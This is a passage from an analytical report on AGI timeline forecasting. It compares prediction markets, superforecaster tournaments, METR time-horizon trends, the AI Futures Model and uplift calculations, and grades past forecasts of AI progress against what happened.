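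The middle half of the Metaculus forecast is more useful for planning. In the latest forecast, participants gave general AI a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036, which is within a ten-year plan made today. The LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The definitions differ, but Metaculus's model-car and quiz tests seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The weak question also shows how a precise test can go wrong. The Decoder, a news site, once reported a median of January 2026 for it, down from October 2042 about a year earlier, but the question was still open after that date. This alone doesn't show that the forecast was poor, since forecasters expect about half of events to happen later than their median. But AI progressed faster than most people expected in this period, and Todd found that superforecasters underestimated it the most. The delay may therefore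 have less to do with AI than with the tests, because somebody has to organise a long, adversarial Turing test, and companies have little reason to pay for one.

### Prices as probabilities

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts on future events. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 44 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 60% chance expects to gain 16 cents by buying it, and someone who thinks the chance is 30% expects to profit by selling it. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so traders read a price of 44 cents as a probability of about 44%.

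Kalshi, a US exchange, runs a market on when OpenAI will achieve AGI. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page in a trading app, the market resolves to Yes if "OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029". The rule doesn't require anyone to test the claim. In April 2026 the price was 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The US regulator's register, CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), lists a Kalshi contract of this kind under a more accurate name, "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?"

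A second Kalshi market pays out if any company, public or private, explicitly says that it has achieved AGI and at least two major business news outlets cover the announcement. Claims of "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" systems do not count. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, prices in June 2026 were 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. That spring, Metaculus participants had given general AI only a 25% chance of arriving by March 2029. Both groups could be right, because a company can announce AGI without building a system that passes the four tests. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of these platforms from February 2025, warns that OpenAI might announce AGI as marketing, so prices on its announcement would overstate the chance of AGI itself.

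Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which an AI exists that is "capable of passing a high quality, adversarial Turing test". The detailed criteria are still a draft, and traders bet play money. The expected year moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2046 by May 2026, while Metaculus forecasters moved their dates later by about three years. Manifold's expected year is an average, so late years can pull it far from the median. One trader noticed that the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier, while the page displayed 2031.

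### Why long-range prices are weak evidence

A bet on a distant event ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if the event happens, and safe bonds yield 4% a year. A dollar in ten years is worth about 68 cents today, so a trader who gives the event a 50% chance should pay at most 34 cents for the contract, and the same for the opposite one. The two contracts together cost $1, so the opposite one costs 34 cents only when the first costs 66. At any price between 34 and 66 cents, this trader does better to buy bonds, so the price can stay well away from 50 cents without giving anyone who believes in 50% a reason to correct it. An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on open positions.

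This may help explain Kalshi's odd prices for later years. Taken literally, they imply a 64% chance that a company will announce AGI in the two and a half years before the start of 2029. If none has by then, the chance that one will in the following two years is only 25% (9 of the remaining 36 percentage points). Traders may have expected companies to make the claim soon or never, or perhaps few people were trading the later contracts carefully.

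Little money is traded on AGI, even when the deadline is close. Struct's data page *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* shows that a contract on Polymarket, another large exchange, had 504 traders and a total volume of $78,000. By comparison, a contract on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company at the end of June had attracted $3.15 million. The AGI contract had about $9,000 of liquidity, the money available to trade against, so one determined person could have moved the price.

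Participants are also self-selected. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI, which probably makes their dates earlier than those of equally skilled forecasters with other interests. Some participants may also have a financial stake. Kalshi bars anyone with important non-public information from its any-company market, but the listed rules do not exclude shareholders in AI companies. Shareholders may buy Yes because they are optimistic, or buy No as insurance in case AI disappoints them, so it is unclear which way they bias the price.

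A different problem is that employees can bet using confidential information. The Information reports that companies are scrambling to stop this. Stopping it would keep the best-informed people out of the market, but if they keep betting, a jump in the price might only mean that someone knows about an upcoming announcement.

The creator of a long-range market may also leave before it resolves. After the creator of a set of yearly AGI markets on Manifold deleted their account, users commenting on *Will we get AGI before 2026?* discussed whether those markets should adopt the rules of *AGI When?*. Traders who had studied the original wording risked holding bets on a different question.

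### Superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided some of these problems by choosing its participants. Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about catastrophic risks and argued in teams to persuade one another. In her write-up of the AI timelines with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' median was 2046. At most 34 of the superforecasters and 24 of the experts answered this question.

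The tournament's definition was easier to meet than Metaculus's, although 80,000 Hours describes the two as the same. It included the Turing test, the exam questions and the programming problems, but replaced Metaculus's Ferrari task with *Montezuma's Revenge*. When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Metaculus median for the harder target was 2040, twenty years before the superforecasters' date for the easier one. The current Metaculus median of 2030 is earlier than the tournament's superforecasters' entire 90% range, though LEAP's superforecasters have since given dates closer to those of experts.

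Participants in the tournament also forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record and a strong interest in AI, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. Samotsvety defined AGI by a demanding Turing test rather than by Bostrom's opinion, and its members had seen ChatGPT, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap between 1% and 31%.

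### Does a good short-range record carry over?

These platforms react much faster than surveys. Between spring and autumn 2026, Metaculus participants brought their median forecast forward by more than two years, while AI Impacts took 21 months to publish survey answers it had collected in December 2024. Pooled forecasts also do well on questions that resolve soon. Metaculus's pooled community forecast would have come second in a quarterly contest for forecasting bots, according to *AI Forecasting Benchmark*. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* found that the site's professional forecasters were well calibrated, meaning that events to which they gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. Their median forecast was more accurate than those of all 32 bots.

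People learn calibration from feedback. A forecaster who answers a hundred short-term questions a year soon finds out if they are overconfident, but nobody has had that feedback on AGI. Samotsvety and the tournament's superforecasters are both skilled at short-term questions, yet they disagree about AGI.

A more basic problem is that a question's wording can affect forecasts more than its time frame does. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which world economic output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. For growth that fast by 2100, without the AI label, their median was 3%. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts' answers were inconsistent by a wider margin, at 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100.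 Respondents may have hurried because the survey, unlike the tournament, was unpaid, but they were skilled forecasters who had just spent months on the subject.

The platforms are also not independent of other forecasts. Metaculus participants list the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update among the main factors affecting their question. In 2022, one of the tournament's teams cited the Metaculus AGI date and suggested deferring to it somewhat because the site had a solid record. Some forecasters may therefore agree on the early 2030s partly because they have read each other's forecasts.

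Forecasters' record on short-range questions is more relevant to the steps on the way to AGI, such as whether an AI will complete a given kind of task by next summer. These questions resolve soon enough for forecasters to learn from their errors. Sarma and colleagues suggest more support for tournaments on intermediate milestones.

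## How do models of computing power and capability trends produce a date?

To forecast a date, a modeller chooses a quantity that drives AI progress, estimates how fast it is growing, and picks the level at which AGI or some earlier milestone arrives. The forecast date is when the quantity reaches that level. Because the modeller writes these assumptions down, a reader who disagrees with the date can find the number responsible and change it. Surveys and prediction markets may not allow this, because people can name a year without explaining how they chose it.

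### Biological anchors

The best-known early model of this kind is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra drafted in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cotra forecast transformative AI rather than AGI. She tried to estimate how much computation a developer would need to train such a system with 2020 methods. Nobody had built one, so she based her estimates on biology. Her anchors ranged from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, roughly 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, to the computation all animal nervous systems have performed during evolution, roughly 10⁴¹. The anchors in between were estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

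Cotra gave each anchor a weight, projected how much computation the richest developer could afford in each future year, and calculated the chance that it would be enough. Her median date was about 2050.

As an invented example, suppose training an AGI takes 10³⁴ operations, and the largest run anyone could afford in 2020 was 10²⁶. The gap is a factor of 100 million, or 26.6 doublings. Suppose also that the computation a dollar buys and the efficiency of algorithms each double every two and a half years, while budgets double every two years. Developers then gain 1.3 doublings a year and close the gap around 2040. But budgets can't outgrow the economy forever. If they stayed flat from 2020, developers would gain only 0.8 doublings a year and close the gap around 2053.

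In this example, each extra factor of ten in the requirement delays the date by two and a half to four years. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differ by 17 factors of ten, so they imply dates more than forty years apart even if everyone agrees about hardware, algorithms and budgets. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she now thought that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough.

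Cotra modelled improvement in algorithms as a trend that continues by itself. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, replaced the trend with a feedback loop in which AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in AI research and chip design. The extra labour speeds up progress in software and hardware, which produces more capable AI, which takes over more tasks. The speed-up is small at first, because the tasks that people still do limit overall progress, but it grows quickly once few of those tasks remain. Davidson's best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them.

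### METR's time horizon

In 2020 forecasters had to base their estimates on brains because no AI could do much useful work. Now they can measure what AI does and extrapolate. The measurement they use most comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then runs an AI on the same tasks. It fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The AI's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An AI with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person five hours, though the AI itself may need only minutes.

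The horizon has been growing at an increasing rate. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That month Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she said her prediction was too low, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November update found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

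These figures have become less precise as they have grown. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the test suite has few very long tasks, that METR often has to guess how long a person would need for them, and that the best models now solve nearly everything else. METR added longer tasks in November, but the full title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), includes the warning that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

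Two outsiders have recently reanalysed the data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, a possible bias that remains untested.

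The other reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), raises a problem for extending the trend. It used 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line through the whole history includes that easy stretch, but the most recent growth does not, because the best models had passed it by 2026.

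### From a horizon to a date

A forecaster who wants to get an AGI date from METR's trend line has to decide how long a horizon AGI would require, and people disagree about this by large factors. The table starts from a horizon of one working week in November 2026 and uses illustrative thresholds. The last column assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Date if doublings always take 3.6 months | Date if each doubling is 10% faster |
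|---|---|---|---|
| Four working weeks | 2.0 | mid-2027 | mid-2027 |
| One working year | 5.6 | mid-2028 | spring 2028 |
| Three working years | 7.2 | early 2029 | mid-2028 |
| A century of work | 12.3 | mid-2030 | early 2029 |
| No finite horizon is enough | unlimited | never | late 2029 |

The last row follows from the arithmetic. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (3.6 months, then 3.24, then 2.92 and so on), infinitely many of them fit into 36 months. Some forecasters think such a trend is realistic, since a person who can manage a three-year project can probably manage a six-year one, but others see no sign of it. If no fixed task length is enough for AGI, the same data lead to "never" when the doubling time stays constant and to 2029 when it keeps shrinking.

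Even large disagreements about a finite threshold change the date only modestly. The AI Futures Project reported in April that Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do. (He uses the 80% horizon, which is shorter than the 50% one.) With his doubling time of four months, this change brings the date forward by only about six months. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about four months at the current pace.

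A more serious objection is that METR's tasks don't resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay any threshold by about five doublings, or a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies. If that is right, the delay gets longer every month.

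Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the gap is much smaller, with horizons on randomly chosen tasks at AI companies two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that it isn't growing quickly. It uses 50% success rather than 80%, which could explain some of the difference from Naam's result, though probably not a factor of ten or more. It also estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. An AI's horizon can therefore vary widely with how easy the work is to check. Much of an ordinary office job is hard to check, so a date based on software tests is probably too early for AGI in the broad sense.

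### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead, uses trends like these to estimate dates for a sequence of milestones. The first is the automated coder. It is followed by the superhuman AI researcher, which can write all the code and also has the judgement of a top research team, and then by TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

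The model tracks "effective compute", meaning the computation used to train the leading AI, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given ability, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. For display, the model converts effective compute into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. In August 2026, the estimate for the leading AI was 161 points, rising by 15 a year.

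A version of Davidson's feedback loop connects the milestones. As AI takes over more programming, researchers can try more ideas, algorithms improve faster, and effective compute grows faster. Overall progress speeds up less than programming does, because experiments still need chips and somebody still has to choose which experiments to run. The authors call this skill "research taste". After the automated coder arrives, the pace depends mostly on how quickly AI acquires research taste and how much better a top researcher's taste is than a typical one's. All three authors use a multiplier of about four for that difference.

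There is little evidence on research taste. Halstead mentions preliminary results from a new organisation, P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans", but only on tasks with verifiable answers. Faisal reports that the models in METR's November update still did worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

The remaining step is to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The original model estimated this from METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe this method as serviceable but badly flawed, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. In August 2026 they added two alternative methods.

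One method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The authors estimate today's uplift and its growth rate, from which the model calculates when AI could do the full range of coding tasks without people. They give this method the most weight because the uplift an automated coder would provide is clearer than the time horizon it would have. However, uplift is hard to measure.

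The other alternative is to use revenue. The leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so the authors extend that relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. If that were ten times today's revenue, continued tenfold annual growth would reach it in a year. The authors expect growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, which would take 14 to 17 months. Revenue may also rise for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a company devoting more of its chips to serving customers, and the authors try to allow for this when they choose their numbers.

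The three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo writes in the AI Futures Project's August update that this agreement struck him because he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results, and that it made him slightly more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods estimate only how much effective compute an automated coder requires, then use the same projection of when AI will reach that level. An error in that projection would shift all three dates together. The authors also concede that they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the result of a simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift figures.

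### The uplift calculation

That simple calculation needs only three numbers, and anyone can redo it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the calculation follows uplift minus one, the part that AI adds. It assumes that this part doubles at a constant rate:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The doubling time applies to uplift minus one, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. These estimates therefore put the arrival of the automated coder in about May 2028.

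| Present uplift | Target uplift | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 8.9 | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 | mid-2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 months | 4.25 | 42 | early 2030 |

The target has little effect on the date. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds only four months, whereas doubling the doubling time adds almost two years.

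Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on present uplift. It is the low end of the 1.04 to 1.2 range found in a METR study. METR thinks this range is too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo also considered a private estimate of 1.7 by Ryan Greenblatt, which covers all the labour in AI research rather than coding alone.

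The evidence for the doubling time is weaker. Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another in April, about seven months later, which implies a doubling time of two months. The April survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo argues that even if staff exaggerate, the growth rate is sound as long as they exaggerate by the same amount each time. But the surveys differ, since the first figure is a median among thirty of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months is a compromise with Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift is growing more slowly.

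The date could therefore be later than spring 2030. That estimate combines a sceptic's figure for present uplift with a growth rate from the self-reports that a sceptic distrusts. An uplift of 1.04 and a ten-month doubling time would give a date around the start of 2034.

### The authors' own dates

The full model gives earlier dates than the simple calculation when AI has already begun to speed up its own development, because the doubling time then shortens over time. Each author also adjusts the result for what they think the model leaves out. In August 2026 they gave these dates for the automated coder.

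| Chance that it has arrived | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | January 2027 | January 2027 | June 2027 |
| 50% | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| 90% | April 2030 | January 2050 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo made the smallest adjustments. One of them brought his date forward by a month, because events seemed to be moving at about three-quarters of the speed described in *AI 2027*. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had also done this in 2025, choosing 2030 when an earlier model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone. He now thinks 2030 was closer to the truth. Halstead thought the model's probabilities for an automated coder were too confident, and cut them from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

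These forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the forecasters' earlier material implied that they allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were assuming none. An organisation that thinks regulation, war or an agreed pause is at all likely should use later dates.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts to later dates in 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026. The AI Futures Model, released at the end of 2025, put full coding automation about three years later than their previous model had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. At that point, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026 they had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, after METR's time horizons grew faster than expected and coding agents became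 much more useful. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, which takes Kokotajlo's from the end of 2030 to about mid-2029.

Early in 2026 some newspapers reported that the group had postponed its forecast to 2034, which was actually the new model's date for superintelligence, a later milestone than AGI. Comparing that date with the 2027 in the scenario's title greatly exaggerated the delay. Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved by less than three years. The group responded to reports like these with a clarification in January 2026. The model's website had probably added to the confusion by showing results for Lifland's inputs unless visitors changed them. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that summarises the clarification, the group has since made Kokotajlo's the default.

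Lifland told AXRP that the dates in *AI 2027* were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. By the time it finished, his median had moved a year later, but the scenario's dates had not changed. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to the scenario to stop readers from misunderstanding the date.

### What changed in November 2026

The August forecasts lasted less than three months. On 5 November METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic, and five days later the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward again.

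METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of test results, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training computation could not explain the change, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The extra speed is 0.9 times the earlier pace, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

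Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of this by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues responded with several new estimates for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of research taste | July or September 2027 |
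| Extending the growth in software uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

Davidson's own simple model implies superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain the feedback loop. That would also put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

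All the authors now expect this milestone in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

February 2027 is the least reliable date in the table. The authors got it by discarding the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate, which was nearly all of them, and relying on the rest. The model had given the observed result less than a 4% chance. The method is reasonable if the model is sound and history took an unlikely path, but the model may be wrong in some way, which would make the remaining futures unreliable too. The authors looked for an error and reached no firm conclusion. The date moved later when they also required the futures to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

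Most of the evidence behind the 1.7 is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Outsiders can check the 1.9 against a published curve, but for the 80% they mostly have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR calls that figure a guess.

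Other forecasters have reacted to METR's findings. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless there had been a deliberate slowdown.

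### Few outside tests

Very few independent teams have tested models like these. The reanalyses by Fithian and ErnestScribbler concern METR's measurements, which are only one input to the AI Futures Model. Visitors to the model's website can enter their own numbers and see how the date changes, but this doesn't test whether the equations are right. One outside forecaster's comment on the AI Futures Project's April update doesn't test the model either, because it only compares his views with those of Lifland and Kokotajlo. He first described himself as between the two, then as close to Lifland, and added that his views weren't very stable.

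The forecasters have partly made up for this by testing the model against events and publishing the results. They reported when their dates moved later as well as earlier, and in November they said plainly that their model had been wrong. They have also fixed errors that an outside reviewer might have caught sooner. Until recently, for example, the model left out the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms.

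In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and had access to the same data, and they had worked together for years. Their medians for the automated coder were still more than two years apart, and their 90% dates were forty years apart. Most of that difference comes from the inputs they chose and the adjustments they made afterwards. An organisation that uses the model is relying on the judgement of whoever set the inputs. Surveys and markets also rely on judgement, but with the model the organisation can see what the judgements were.

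## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2032 until then, but forecasters have also predicted many nearer events, such as test scores, company revenue and mathematical proofs, and the dates for many of these have passed. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress.

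Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies mostly predicted advances too early, though not by much. Todd thinks that anyone who read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
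| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | about 3 hours (most LEAP panellists) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

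FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. Todd made his forecast as a member of the LEAP panel, where most people expected even less progress, and he thought AI wouldn't reach 97% until 2030. He gives two reasons for his error. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he wasn't sure it would stay fast, he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentage gains. On a test like this, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a score can increase slowly for years and then rapidly.

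The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025, so the odds of solving a problem rose roughly 33-fold, from 1:49 to 2:3. Another 33-fold rise would give a score of about 96% at the end of 2026. This simple extrapolation would have beaten nearly everyone on the panel, but it relies on the end-2025 score, which nobody had when Todd made his forecast.

A new AI model nearly reached experts' forecast of the time horizon for the end of 2026 before the survey had closed. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened the survey on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR posted a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

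### Were experts better than superforecasters?

Todd's ranking of the groups is less secure than his finding that nearly all of them underestimated the pace of progress. On the time horizon, the superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours, slightly closer to the actual figure than the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* offers a larger comparison, scoring the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and much better than educated members of the public. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

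One group predicted test scores much more accurately. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 volunteers, the same people whose early dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) appear in the section on surveys.

| Question | Level given to volunteers | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; an engineer's reference solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
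| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

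The volunteers' forecasts were close on most of the tests and too high on one. They had some help with FrontierMath, because OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported score of 24%, while the survey was open. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) points out that this score was already higher than the median volunteer had predicted for the end of 2025 before the announcement.

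The survey's volunteers had unusually high expectations of AI, but their worst error was underestimating revenue, which came out at nearly double their forecast. The survey had given them a starting figure from August 2024, and by December the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct figure, the two- to threefold annual growth that many volunteers assumed would have produced at most $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

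### Company leaders

How accurate the leaders were depends on which of their statements are counted. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), published by the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, grades high-profile predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four wrong. Three of those four came from company leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Elon Musk predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code.

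Five predictions is a tiny sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. It also scores each one as a hit or a miss, so a prediction that comes true four months late counts as a failure, whereas Todd would call it nearly right. Predictions can have problems besides lateness. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged that Amodei's prediction was probably false in the straightforward sense, even though he had called it "absolutely true". It advises against putting much trust in his offhand remarks, since he has an incentive to suggest both that he was right and that AI is moving fast.

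It is too early to judge the boldest forecasts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's prediction that AI will be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Altman's that AGI will probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidency. Anthropic's official forecast of March 2025 put "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, a wait of about 22 months. Todd's correction multiplies that wait by one to three, which gives a date between early 2027 and autumn 2030. Todd based the correction on much shorter forecasts, though, and nobody knows whether it holds for a wait of two years.

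### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors

*AI 2027* contains far more checkable detail than a chief executive's remark. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first year with events. For each numerical prediction, it estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading AI company's value reaching $500 billion in June, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. It took about six months instead of two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace.

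A review of the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. According to the review, probably no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

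The result depends on some of the graders' choices. Counting every prediction equally, instead of grouping them by subject, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error. The lower figure seems fairer, since readers in 2025 could see only the published curve.

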